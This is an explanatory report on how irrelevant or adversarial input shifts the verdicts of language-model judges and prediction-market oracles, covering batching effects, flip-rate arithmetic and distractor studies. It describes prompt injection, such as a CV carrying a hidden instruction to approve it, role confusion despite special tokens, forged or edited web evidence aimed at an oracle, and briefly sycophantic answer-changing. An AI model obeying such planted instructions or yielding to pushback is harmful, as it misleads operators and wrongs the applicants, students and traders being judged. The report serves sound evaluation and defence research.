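# How irrelevant or adversarial input changes the verdicts of language-model judges and oracles

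## What automated judges and oracles read, and how a verdict is tested

A large language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time. Most people know these models as chatbots, but organisations also use them to make decisions, such as whether a student's short answer is correct, whether a social media comment is harmful, which job applicants get an interview, or whether an event that people have bet on took place. A model is a *judge* if it scores, ranks or classifies material it is given, and an *oracle* if it reports a fact about the world on which a payment or some other automatic action depends.

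The verdict depends on all the input text. Some of that text may be irrelevant to the case, and someone with an interest in the result may have written some of it.

### A judge as a function

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey that sifted 863 works and kept 45, write a judge as a function:

R = P(X, C)

X is the material to evaluate. C is the surrounding context, which consists of the task instructions, the criteria, any worked examples and the history of the exchange. R is the verdict, which may be a number, a label, a ranking or a written rationale. The task depends on how many items X contains. The judge scores a single item by itself, such as by giving an essay 7 out of 10. It picks the better of two items and ranks three or more. When a judge compares or ranks, the input includes the competing items, so the verdict on an essay can change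 even if the essay stays the same.

The formula separates the material, X, from its surroundings, C. A broader term is more useful for tracing what changed a verdict, so *context* here means everything the model reads before its verdict, X and C together.

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, treat each combination of model and prompt as a separate judge. They started with 37 models and five kinds of prompt, and found that the best prompt depends heavily on the model. A claim that a model is a reliable judge is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the prompt.

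### Prediction markets, resolution and oracles

On a *prediction market*, people trade contracts whose payout depends on the outcome of a future event. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes the common design, in which a contract pays $1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. Traders often take the price as a probability. Someone who thinks an event is 50% likely has a reason to buy at 30 cents, and such purchases push the price up. *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a rule proposed by the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, puts 2025 trading on the markets registered with the agency above $25 billion.

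*Resolution* is the decision on which outcome occurred. On Polymarket, a large prediction market platform, holders then redeem each winning token for $1, and the other tokens become worthless. Each market has a title and a set of rules, and the rules determine how it resolves if the two conflict. The rules specify the source that settles the question, the end date and how to handle ambiguous situations.

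Kota distinguishes resolving a market from forecasting. A forecaster assigns a probability to an uncertain event, and the test is whether events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. A resolver judges from the available evidence whether a past event met written criteria. Resolving is closer to fact-checking, and skill at one task doesn't necessarily carry over to the other.

Many markets run on a blockchain, where a program called a smart contract makes the payments. The contract cannot look up the news, because every computer on the network has to repeat the same calculation and get the same result, and a web query may return different things at different times. Something outside the chain, called an oracle, has to supply the facts that determine the payments. It can be a data feed, a company's staff, a vote or a language model. Polymarket settles its event markets through an *optimistic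 oracle*, which accepts a proposed answer unless someone challenges it within a set time.

A language-model oracle of the kind Kota built first searches for each question and retrieves up to ten sources. The software combines them into a packet with the question, the search query and the time of retrieval. For each source, the packet includes a title, an address, a publication date and some extracted highlights. In this design, the packet is the model's only current information about the world, and the search engine has already selected which sources it contains.

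An invented market will serve as a running example: "Will countries A and B sign a trade agreement by 30 June?" Under its rules, Yes requires the signatures of both governments by the end of that day, and an agreement in principle does not count. A language model decides from five web pages:

1. a press release of 29 June from A's trade ministry, announcing the end of negotiations and a signing ceremony "in the coming days";
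2. a news agency's report of 1 July on the ceremony, which took place that morning;
3. a newspaper article of 30 June with the headline "A and B seal trade deal";
4. an online encyclopedia's article on relations between A and B, which anyone can edit;
5. a blogger's post on the history of tariffs between the two countries.

The ministers signed one day late, so the correct verdict is No. The newspaper's headline suggests otherwise to anyone who skips the rules.

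### Who can write to the input

The input of a judge or oracle has up to six parts, and different people can write to each.

| Part of the input | What it holds | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator instructions | The task and the form of the answer | The operator of the system; on some platforms, the creator of the market |
| Rules | A marking scheme, a content policy, a market's resolution rules | The teacher, platform or market creator; on Polymarket, the platform can add clarifications during trading |
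| The case | An essay, a comment, a CV, a market's question | The person whose work is under judgement; for a market, whoever drafts the question |
| Retrieved evidence | Web pages, documents, data | Anyone who can publish or edit a page that the search finds; whoever collects evidence by hand |
| Other cases | Further items in the same prompt | The authors of those items; the operator decides which items share a prompt |
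| Earlier verdicts | Answers already given, by this model or another | The model that gave them and, indirectly, everyone whose text shaped them |

The operator is often not neutral, and one person can control several of the items in this table. Gensyn's *Create a Market* explains that on Delphi, a prediction-market platform, the creator of a market chooses the judge model, the data sources and the prompt that settles the question. Under one option, which uses models whose calculation anyone can repeat, the creator also retrieves the data by hand, according to Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works*. FalconX's *Innovations in Prediction Markets*, a trading firm's account of the system, notes that repeating the run proves that the model produced this verdict from this input, but not that the input was true.

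A proposal on the site of the investment firm a16z crypto would lock the model and the prompt on the blockchain when the contract is created, so that nobody could rewrite the instructions after bets are placed. Retrieved evidence would remain as open to manipulation as before, because nobody can lock in advance the pages that will report an event.

The software joins all six parts into a single sequence of *tokens*, the words and fragments of words that the model processes, and the model computes the probability of each next token from everything that precedes it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with databases, where an engineer can make it impossible for stored data to run as a command. A language model has no such inherent division between data and commands. In his example,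 an applicant sends a CV to a recruiter's scoring system with a hidden instruction to approve it, and the model may follow the instruction as if the recruiter had written it. Placing instructions inside material that the model should treat only as data is called *prompt injection*.

Developers use special tokens to mark where the operator's text ends and a user's or a tool's text begins. These markers differ considerably between model families, according to *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026). But a marker is only another token in the sequence. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) examined the internal states of four model architectures and found that a passage's style determined which role the model assigned to it, and that the markers did not provide a reliable boundary.

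The same mechanism ties together cases that have nothing to do with each other. To save money, operators often put many items into one prompt. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, write the probability of the verdict on item t as

p(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

where x is the text of all the items and y₍<t₎ stands for the verdicts already written. In a batch of 25, the model has read 24 other items and eleven of its own verdicts before it writes the twelfth. Operators who batch assume that none of this matters to the result, and nothing in the design of the model makes the assumption true.

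### Three demands on a verdict

A good judge has to be stable, resistant and sensitive.

*Stability* is whether a verdict stays the same when the input includes *irrelevant context*, meaning text or images that should not affect the correct answer and that nobody added to change the verdict. If the search for the trade agreement also returns a page about the weather in A, the verdict should still be No.

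*Resistance* concerns *adversarial context*, which is material put into the input to change the verdict. If a trader who holds Yes contracts edits the encyclopedia article to give 29 June as the date of signature, the verdict should still be No.

*Sensitivity* is the opposite requirement, that the verdict should change when a relevant fact changes. If the ceremony had taken place on 30 June and the agency had reported it that day, the verdict should be Yes, even though only a date or two on the five pages would differ.

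Tests for stability and sensitivity are older than language-model judges. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) proposed two in *Beyond Accuracy*. An invariance test checks that a harmless edit does not change the output, and a directional expectation test checks that an edit changes it in the expected direction. They applied both to commercial software that rates the sentiment of a text. With Google's product, swapping one place name for another in tweets about airlines changed the prediction in 20.8% of cases, and adding a plainly negative phrase made the predicted sentiment more positive in 34.6%.

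Work on judges has mostly studied stability. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) show why stability alone is not enough. They define *invariance* as the probability that a verdict stays the same under an edit that leaves the correct verdict unchanged, and *sensitivity* as the probability that the verdict changes under an edit that alters the correct one. A judge that always returns No has the best possible invariance, 1, but a sensitivity of 0.

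A judge that always answers No also meets the demand for resistance, since no attacker can persuade it to answer Yes. It also gets the trade agreement right. On the 1,189 real market questions that Kota used, 701 of which ended in No, it would be right 59% of the time without reading anything. Averaging the two scores does not distinguish it from a judge that changes its verdict at every edit, however trivial, because both average one half. Chen and colleagues therefore insist on reporting both scores.

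Their measurements suggest that the problem also occurs in practice. They asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence, and had human annotators decide which edits ought to matter. With the judges set to a comparable level of invariance, the verdict held under 94.5% of the harmless edits. It changed under only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. The test covered only overstated scientific claims, and the figure may be quite different for market questions.

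Whether an edit is harmless depends on the criterion and has little to do with the edit's size. Rewriting a paragraph in a more formal tone should affect a verdict on tone but not one on whether a claim is justified. The tiny edit from "30 June" to "1 July" decides the outcome of the trade market.

A judge's resistance to misleading input can conflict with its sensitivity to relevant evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes between a model giving up a correct answer because a user pushes back without new information and correcting a wrong one after seeing relevant evidence. Both look like a changed answer from outside, and training that makes a model stubborn can reduce both. Oracles face a further difficulty because adversarial context can take the form of evidence. A forged report of a ceremony on 30 June may match a true one word for word. The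 judge then can't accept the true report and reject the forged one from the wording alone, and needs to know where the page came from.

### Counting changed verdicts

Three measures recur in the research. *Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match the correct answer. The *flip rate* is the share of verdicts that change between two versions of the input, such as with and without an added page. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which adversarial context produces the verdict the attacker wanted.

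Accuracy can hide changes in a judge's verdicts. Suppose a judge gives 100 yes-or-no verdicts, 80 of them right, and then decides the same cases again with irrelevant text added to each.

| | Right with added text | Wrong with added text | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right without it | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong without it | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is 80% both times, but 16 of the 100 decisions have changed, and eight people who had a correct verdict now have a wrong one. *TIVS* (2026), a study of models that process images, gives the general arithmetic. The change in the number of right answers is the number of corrected verdicts minus the number of newly wrong ones, here 8 − 8 = 0. For yes-or-no questions, the number of flips is the sum of the two, here 8 + 8 = 16. With 20 wrong verdicts at the start, up to 40 of the 100 decisions could change without changing accuracy.

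*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found that when language models were compressed to make them cheaper to run, roughly as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The paper offers an explanation for this balance, which looks contrived when right verdicts outnumber wrong ones four to one. An answer changes easily when the model gives its two leading options nearly equal probability, and that happens more often when the answer is wrong. Wrong answers are fewer but more likely to change, so the number of changes in each direction is similar. In one compressed 70-billion-parameter model, 5.0% of the previously correct answers to a multiple-choice exam changed, compared with 13.2% of the incorrect ones.

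Irrelevant text can have the same effect. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words in front of exam questions. On one set of questions, GPT-4.1's average accuracy did not change, but its chance of answering a given question correctly shifted up or down by an average of 4.3 percentage points. In the worst-affected tenth of questions, it fell by 19.7 points. These models were answering questions rather than judging, but an operator who watched only the average would have missed the effect in both cases.

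A flip rate needs a baseline, because some judges give different verdicts on identical input. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) repeated the same requests and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13–0.24% of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped 5–10%. A 16% flip rate after adding a page to the input would be strong evidence that the page changed Haiku's verdicts, but much weaker evidence that it changed Sonnet's.

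Studies also differ in which changes they count when there are more than two possible verdicts. Dutta and colleagues leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), in which judges label a text as neutral or as biased in one of two directions, counts every change. It compares each judge's verdict with the same judge's verdict on the clean text, and states that this measures stability, not correctness. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that more accurate models flip less, but a low flip rate does not guarantee accuracy, because an item that keeps the same wrong answer never flips.

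A judge may still be vulnerable to attack even if it is accurate on ordinary cases and irrelevant text rarely changes its verdicts. Biskupski and Kleber report that their better judges agreed closely with human labels, but state that they did not study the judges' resistance to malicious input.

The attack success rate counts only verdicts the attacker wanted, whereas the flip rate counts changes in either direction. If a clumsy forgery backfires and changes the verdict from the Yes the attacker wanted to a No, it counts as a flip but not as a successful attack. The attack success rate also has to be compared with how often the oracle gives the same wrong verdict without an attack. If attackers try for Yes on 100 markets whose correct verdict is No and get it on 30, the attack success rate is 30%. But if the oracle wrongly answers Yes on 12 of those markets without an attack, up to 12 of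 the 30 successes may be ordinary mistakes, and the attacks certainly caused only 18.

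## How unrelated text and neighbouring items change a verdict

A verdict can change even when nobody is trying to change it. One common cause is batching, where an operator puts several items in one prompt to pay for the instructions once instead of once per item. Xie and Alanwar cite Pipal and colleagues (2026), who found that batches of 25 to 100 items cut token costs by more than 80% in social-science annotation and lost less than 2 points of accuracy. But accuracy is an average over all the items, so an individual verdict, such as a student's grade, can change even when the average barely does.

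### The same items in different batches

In October 2026, Xie and Alanwar studied individual verdicts. They call a judge *separable* if its verdict on an item does not depend on which other items share the prompt, the order of those items, or the item's own position in the list. In symbols, if Yᵢ(c) is the verdict on item i in context c, then Yᵢ(c) = Yᵢ(c′) for every item i and any two contexts c and c′.

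They used three tasks with 2,000 items each:

- **Harm.** The judge rates social media comments on a five-level scale, and the decision is whether a comment reaches the level of insults or harassment aimed at a person.
- **Grading.** The judge compares a student's short science answer with a reference answer, and the decision is whether it is fully correct.
- **Stars.** The judge guesses from the text of a review how many stars the customer gave, and the decision is whether it was four or more.

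Five open-weight models did the judging, each with 4 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, and the usual measure of its size). Each model first judged every item on its own, then judged them all three more times in randomly shuffled batches of 25. The models always wrote their most probable answer, so random sampling didn't change any verdicts.

On harm and grading, a new shuffle changed 11–22% of the decisions. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because models also react to trivial edits. Renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction, whichever had the larger effect, changed 4.2–8.4% of decisions, depending on the model and task. A new shuffle changed 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more. Four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters were more stable, but a new shuffle still changed 6–15% of their decisions, 4.2 to 9.1 points more than the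 trivial edits did.

Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, graded one student's answer differently depending on which other answers were in the batch. The question asks how an organism's range of tolerance relates to its optimum condition, and the reference answer is that the optimum lies within the range. The student wrote the same thing, slightly clumsily, and a human grader marked it correct. The model also marked it correct when it graded the answer alone, with a probability of 0.97. In three random batches, it marked the answer only partially correct in the first, with a probability that rounds to 1.00, partially correct in the second, with 0.85, and correct in the third, with 1.00. Renaming the labels and rewording the instruction did not change the grade in the first batch. The model's confidence alone would have given an operator no reason to suspect any of these grades.

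The usual quality check would not have caught the problem either. It compares the judge's scores with human labels using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. When the models graded items in batches instead of one at a time, the AUROC of the five smaller models changed by −0.033 to +0.010. The AUROC of the four larger models rose by 0.011 to 0.057 on the harm task, even though 8.4–14.6% of their harm decisions changed between shuffles.

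AUROC also doesn't reflect changes in the judge's threshold for flagging items, because it depends only on how the judge ranks them. Google's Gemma-4 flagged 49% of the comments as harmful when it read them one at a time and 31% when it read them in batches, but its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.827 to 0.835. A platform that switched to batches to save money would have removed far fewer comments under the same policy.

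Xie and Alanwar first noticed the effect in a moderation system for Chinese video comments that uses a closed commercial model. On two public test sets, judging 16 comments per request instead of one changed 9.2% and 10.7% of the decisions. Rerunning identical batches changed only 1.7% and 1.5%.

### Two channels

Neighbouring items can affect a verdict through their texts (the *text channel*) and through the verdicts the model has already written about them (the *verdict channel*). The two normally change together, since the model writes new verdicts for new neighbours.

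To separate the effect of the neighbouring texts from that of the earlier verdicts, the researchers stopped the model just before it wrote the verdict on a chosen item, edited what it had read or written so far, and recorded the probabilities of the next digit. They tested 200 items per task, each in the middle of a batch and again at the end. On the harm and grading tasks, swapping in the earlier verdicts from another batch while keeping the texts changed 7–23% of the decisions. Swapping in the other batch's texts while keeping the verdicts changed 9–26%. Making both swaps changed 9–22%, in most cases no more than either swap alone, so the two effects overlap.

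The content of the earlier verdicts matters, as well as their presence. Lowering each of them by one level changed 8–54% of the decisions on the chosen item, even though the instructions said that each answer is graded on its own. A judge that has given low grades to eleven items is therefore likely to grade the twelfth differently than it otherwise would.

### Why small shifts flip many verdicts

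How can so many decisions change when AUROC hardly moves? Xie and Alanwar answer with a simple model of a judge. Suppose that the judge forms a hidden score z for each item and says yes if z is above a cutoff h. The score has two parts:

z = μ + e

Here μ is the item's average score over all the contexts it could appear in, and e is the amount this context adds or subtracts. We scale scores so that z has variance 1, and D is the share of that variance that comes from the context. Then e has variance D and μ has variance 1 − D. We assume both are normally distributed.

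Now put the same item into two unrelated contexts. The scores are μ + e and μ + e′. They have only μ in common, so their correlation is

ρ = 1 − D

The verdict flips if one score lies above the cutoff and the other below it. The probability is easiest to find when the cutoff is at the median, so that h = 0 and half of all verdicts are yes. Two scores with correlation ρ can be written as

z = u  and  z′ = ρu + √(1 − ρ²) v

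where u and v are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Treat u and v as the coordinates of a point on a sheet of paper. The cloud of possible points is round, with the same density in every direction from the centre. The verdict in the first context is yes on one side of a straight line through the centre. The verdict in the second context is yes on one side of another such line, which is tilted by the angle θ = arccos(ρ). The two verdicts disagree only in the two opposite wedges between the lines. Each wedge has the angle θ, and a full circle is 2π, so

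P(flip) = 2θ / 2π = arccos(ρ) / π

| Context's share of the variance, D | Correlation, ρ | arccos(ρ) | Verdicts that flip |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.142 | 4.5% |
| 6% | 0.94 | 0.348 | 11.1% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.451 | 14.4% |
| 24% | 0.76 | 0.708 | 22.5% |

A context that accounts for 1% of the variance in scores thus flips about one decision in 22. Ten times as much variance flips about three times as many decisions, because arccos(1 − D) is close to √(2D) when D is small, and √10 is about 3.2.

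The square root arises because a verdict can flip only if the item's score is close enough to the cutoff for the context to move it across. How close depends on the typical size of the shift, which is its standard deviation, the square root of its variance. When D is 1%, the typical shift is a tenth of the scores' standard deviation. That is small, but when the cutoff is in the middle of the bell curve, many items lie that close to it. Under this model, AUROC falls roughly in proportion to the variance, so a share of 1% barely lowers it.

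Fewer items lie near the cutoff when it is further from the average, so fewer decisions flip. For small D, moving the cutoff from the average to h standard deviations away multiplies the number of flips by about e^(−h²/2). If only scores more than one standard deviation above the average get a yes, which is about 16% of items, a context share of 1% flips 2.7% of the decisions, compared with 4.5% when the cutoff is at the average.

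For harm and grading, the estimated context share was between 6% and 24% for the five smaller language models. The formula converts these shares into flip rates of 11–22.5%, very close to the measured rates, but this is weak evidence because the researchers estimated the shares from the flips. A better test is whether the statistical model can predict how many items receive mixed verdicts across several batches, since it was not fitted to that pattern. Across six batches, between 24.5% and 49.9% of items received mixed verdicts, and the statistical model predicted these percentages with an average error of 0.4 points. Across fifteen batches, its prediction was 1.8 points too low. This suggests context matters more for some items than for others, whereas the statistical model assumes the same variance for all.

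### What repeated grading leaves

An operator might grade the same batch in several different orders and take the majority verdict on each item. Xie and Alanwar tried this with up to nine orders and compared the majority verdicts from two different shuffles. With three orders, 71–76% of the flips remained, with five, 60–69%, and with nine, 52–60%. Nine orders also cost nine times as much, which more than cancels the saving from batching.

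Part of the reason is that reordering changes the item's position and the order of its neighbours, but keeps the same 24 neighbours. Order is the larger influence, accounting for 42–69% of the context's variance in the main experiment, and the item's own position accounts for another 9–32%. In the voting runs, the choice of items in the batch accounted for 11–22%, or 17% when the results for all models and tasks were pooled.

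Write M for the variance that comes from the choice of neighbours and R for the rest of the context's variance. Averaging the scores over m orders reduces it to

M + R/m

so no number of orders can bring it below M. With M at 17% of the total and nine orders, 0.17 + 0.83/9 = 0.26 of the variance remains. Flips follow the square root, and √0.26 is 0.51. Even averaged scores would therefore leave about half of the flips.

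A majority vote does somewhat worse than an average because it counts a score just above the cutoff as much as one far above it. Xie and Alanwar calculate that, if the choice of neighbours had no effect, taking a majority of nine votes would leave 42–45% of the flips, while averaging the scores would leave 34–37%.

Grading each item in several entirely new batches also averages over the neighbours, but it removes little of the disagreement with single-item verdicts. The majority verdict of fifteen independent batches differed from the single-item verdict on 8.4–17.8% of the items, compared with 10.9–19.8% for one batch. Much of the disagreement is therefore systematic. Batching shifts the verdicts on particular items in a consistent direction, and adding more batches shows that shift more clearly but does not remove it.

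A single-item verdict is not necessarily correct. On items where it differed from the majority verdict across fifteen batches, the majority verdict matched the human label more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task. Grading one item per prompt is still a good idea because the verdict then doesn't depend on other people's work.

### Pictures, stories and filler

Other items in a batch resemble the case being judged, but researchers have also added unrelated material. The simplest judgment this material can affect is a yes or no.

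Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, gave four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters yes-or-no questions about images and inserted random passages from Wikipedia. These passages changed between 2.3% and 20.5% of the answers, depending on the model and the set of questions. In most settings, the models answered "yes" less often with the passages than without them.

The mechanism they propose starts from *attention*, the operation by which a model weighs the tokens it has read. The weights have to add up to 1, so added tokens take some weight from the original ones. If the original input keeps a share λ of the weight, the model's preference for "yes" over "no" becomes approximately

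m′ = λm + (1 − λ)k

where m is the preference without the passage and k is the pull of the passage itself. The derivation is rough, since it assumes that the original tokens keep their standing relative to each other and that the later stages of the calculation behave almost linearly. But a straight line fits the measurements well. For the model LLaVA-1.5-7B on one set of questions it was m′ = 0.55m − 1.05, with m measured as the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. For the answer to remain "yes", m had to exceed 1.05/0.55 = 1.91, which corresponds to a probability of 87%. Without the passage, anything above 50% was enough.

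This differs from the random shifts in the threshold model because every item moves by the same rule. But as in that model, flips were most frequent among answers that were already close calls.

How a passage is presented can affect a verdict far more than the passage itself. When the researchers introduced the text as a caption "possibly related" to the image, the flip rate of Qwen2-VL-7B on one set of questions rose from 4.3% to 42.0%, and nearly all the flips went from "yes" to "no". This wording adds a misleading hint to the irrelevant passage.

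#### Images the judge should ignore

*It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can ignore extra material when explicitly told to. It used 200 English sentences, each containing an expression that can be literal or figurative. For example, someone who "kicked the bucket" may have died or may have struck a bucket with their foot. Thirteen models that read both text and images had to choose among four labels, from fully figurative to fully literal, based on the sentence alone. The researchers presented each sentence without an image, with an image of its actual meaning, and with an image of the opposite meaning.

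The images did not pull the labels towards what they depicted, contrary to what the researchers expected. A matching image changed 20.5% of the labels and a misleading one 19.4%. Where the label differed between the two images, it moved towards the meaning shown in only 37% of cases, fewer than chance would produce. Agreement with the human annotators was 54.4% without an image, 53.7% with a matching one and 54.7% with a misleading one.

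For comparison, the researchers left the image in place and deleted only the paragraph telling the judge to ignore it, which changed 11.6% of the labels. The instruction had some effect, but adding an image had a larger one, even with the instruction present. Judges that agreed better with people changed fewer labels, but they still changed some. Among the seven that passed a statistical test for replacing a human annotator in at least one configuration, a matching image changed 15.9% of the labels, against 25.8% among the other six. The steadiest judge, GPT-5.2, changed 10.0% with a matching image and 9.1% with a misleading one, only slightly more than the 7.7% from deleting the instruction.

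#### Stories before a moral verdict

For other judges, the content does matter. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short everyday stories from a psychological database before 250 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. In a pleasant story, "you" have a leisurely breakfast with the newspaper; in a neutral one, you brush out a complicated hairdo; in an unpleasant one, a drunk man grabs your sleeve at a station. The word "later" linked the story to the post. They paired every post with every story, using ten stories of each kind.

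The table gives the average probability that two of the four models assigned to the main verdicts.

| Story before the post | Qwen3-4B: poster at fault | Qwen3-4B: poster not at fault | GPT-4.1: poster at fault | GPT-4.1: poster not at fault |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 48.5% | 46.6% | 6.1% | 87.3% |
| Pleasant | 23.4% | 74.8% | 5.4% | 87.8% |
| Neutral | 22.1% | 72.8% | 5.7% | 87.2% |
| Unpleasant | 12.4% | 78.9% | 5.4% | 84.5% |

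A story about brushing hair moved Qwen3-4B from an even split to siding with the poster in about three quarters of cases. The unpleasant stories moved it further in the same direction. GPT-4.1, a much stronger commercial model from OpenAI, moved by less than 3 points.

GPT-4.1 was less steady on a second task, in which the models judged 500 brief descriptions of everyday actions. Its average probability for "It's wrong" rose from 29.0% to 35.5% after a neutral story, more than after a pleasant or an unpleasant one. For Qwen3-4B, that probability rose from 11.9% to 33.1% after an unpleasant story. Unpleasant stories therefore made Qwen harsher on these actions but more lenient towards the Reddit posters, so it is hard to predict the direction of the error and correct for it.

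The researchers put these stories into the operator's instructions and presented them as the model's own experience, which may have given them more influence than a stray web page in an oracle's packet would have. On a separate task, in which the models chose what they themselves would do, an instruction to disregard morally irrelevant circumstances did not reliably reduce the effect, and it increased the effect for two models.

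#### Filler around the case or inside an answer

Filler that doesn't mention people or emotions can also make models less accurate, although there is less evidence for this. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) tested three small OpenAI models on 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams. It added a block of 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery before and after each question. In another version, it inserted two such sentences between every sentence of the question and between the answer options. Accuracy generally fell and the ranking of the models changed, but the same edit sometimes raised one model's accuracy and lowered another's.

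The paper presents this as a demonstration and draws no firm conclusions, which seems right because, with 100 questions and an accuracy near 50%, each score has a standard error of 5 points. The prompts also had all line breaks removed so that the models could not find the question by its layout, which may account for some of the drop. The models were answering questions rather than judging someone else's work, but an oracle that has to find one relevant date in a long packet of pages faces a similar task.

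When a judge compares two answers, it also matters where the filler appears. In *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) first had a judge pick the better of two chatbot answers. They then appended a paragraph about pasta and foreign desserts to the losing answer and asked again. Because the paragraph is irrelevant to the question, it should count against the losing answer if it counts at all, so a reversal is hard to defend.

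The study tested three open models with 7 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini as judges, using answers from two public collections with human preferences. The distracting paragraph considerably reduced the judges' agreement with those preferences, which was not high to start with. Mistral-7B agreed with people in 38–59% of more than 23,000 unaltered comparisons, depending on the type of question, and Qwen2.5-7B agreed in 56–69% of more than 17,000. The study treats the paragraph as an attack, alongside edits to an answer's length and tone. The paragraph can reverse a comparison even though it contains no argument or instruction in the answer's favour.

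### Safety judges that barely moved

In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) got a different result with a larger and more varied set of judges. They tested thirteen judges that decide whether a request to a chatbot is safe, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, several open models and three models trained for safety classification. One dataset contained 194 English requests built around slang or events from after July 2024, which the models were unlikely to know. Another contained 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, about half of which required local knowledge.

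Human annotators wrote a short explanation for each unfamiliar term. The judges received each request with no explanation, with the right one, or with one that belonged to a different request. The mismatched explanation is a realistic distractor, because a search for background material will sometimes return the wrong entry.

The researchers measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged requests that were unsafe with the share of unsafe requests that the judge flagged. On the English dataset, the right explanation raised the score by 0.06 on average. The wrong explanation left most judges' scores almost unchanged on both datasets, and the same was true when they judged the chatbot's replies as well as the requests.

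This is strong evidence that irrelevant text did not push these judges heavily towards "safe" or "unsafe", as the Wikipedia passages pushed the small image models towards "no", because such a shift would usually have been visible in the F1 score. The judges also made some use of relevant explanations, so they cannot simply have ignored everything after the request.

Other experiments in the same study suggest that the verdicts were stable partly because the judges relied little on the safety policy in the prompt. The researchers rewrote the policy, for example so that any mention of sexual content became unsafe and any mention of self-harm became safe. On the multilingual requests, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. Removing the policy made almost no difference to accuracy. When the researchers kept the content of the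 rules but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 1" and "category 2", the judges followed the changed rules more than twice as well.

Alloula and colleagues conclude that these judges rely on a notion of safety they acquired in training and are slow to depart from it. Irrelevant text is less likely to change such a judge's verdicts, but so are its operator's instructions. For an oracle, the added robustness would not be worth this loss of control, because an oracle has to apply a market's rules as written, even if they define an event in an unusual way.

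### Ambiguity, size or the choice of metric

Three differences between the studies could explain why some judges moved so much and others so little.

Ambiguity explains some of these flips. In Xie and Alanwar's experiments, reshuffling the items changed only 2.9–3.9% of decisions on star ratings, where the models' scores were almost always in line with the true rating (an AUROC of 0.96). On harm and grading, AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.83, and the flip rates were several times higher. Decisions flipped 14–38% of the time for items a model was unsure about when judging them alone, compared with 6–21% for items it was sure about.

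The safety requests, however, were not easy. Annotators had written many of the safe ones to resemble unsafe ones, and the judges' balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe requests equal weight, was only about 67%. Whether a verdict flips seems to depend on how undecided the judge is rather than on how difficult the case is. A judge that is firmly wrong gives a score far from its cutoff, so its verdict does not flip. Alloula and colleagues found that judges changed their verdicts more often on requests with rare words, which fits this explanation because the judges had presumably learned less about those words in training.

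Model size is a weaker explanation. GPT-4.1 was much steadier than Qwen3-4B on the Reddit posts, but the two models differ in training as well as size. In an earlier run of the batching experiment, renaming the labels changed 3.2% of decisions for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 1.1% for the 8-billion-parameter one, while batching changed about 13% for both. In the main harm sample, batched verdicts differed from single-item verdicts on 12.0% of comments for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 17.0% for the 32-billion-parameter one. Some small safety judges also held steady.

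None of these seven studies tested a frontier model from late 2026. The strongest they tested were older models such as GPT-5.2. A model's results in one of these experiments are a poor guide to how stable its successor's verdicts will be.

The choice of metric probably explains most of the apparent contradiction. An overall score can stay almost the same while many individual verdicts change, as accuracy did in the earlier example of 100 verdicts. The table gives cases from four of the studies. Sometimes the overall score changes too. On the question set listed for Wang and colleagues, the passage changed 20.5% of the answers of another model, Qwen2-VL-2B, and lowered its accuracy by 10.6 points.

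| Study | Added material | Change in the overall score | Individual verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and Alanwar | 24 other items, on harm and grading | AUROC: −0.033 to +0.010 | 11–22% between shuffles |
| Omar and colleagues | An image beside a sentence | Agreement with people: −0.7 points (matching image), +0.3 (misleading) | 20.5% (matching), 19.4% (misleading) |
| Wang and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B on one question set | A Wikipedia passage | Accuracy: +0.1 points | 9.0% |
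| Alloula and colleagues, multilingual requests | An explanation of a term | F1: no consistent change | Under 30%, with right or wrong explanations |

The claim in the last row that the safety judges are robust to irrelevant context rests on F1, an aggregate score that can hide changes in individual verdicts. When an explanation was added, the judges kept their verdicts on more than 70% of the multilingual requests, and they changed them about twice as often on the English ones. These counts include right explanations, which should change some verdicts, as well as wrong ones, and some of the changes will be ordinary variation between runs. But the judges that changed most with the right explanation also tended to change most with the wrong one, which suggests that irrelevant text did affect individual verdicts.

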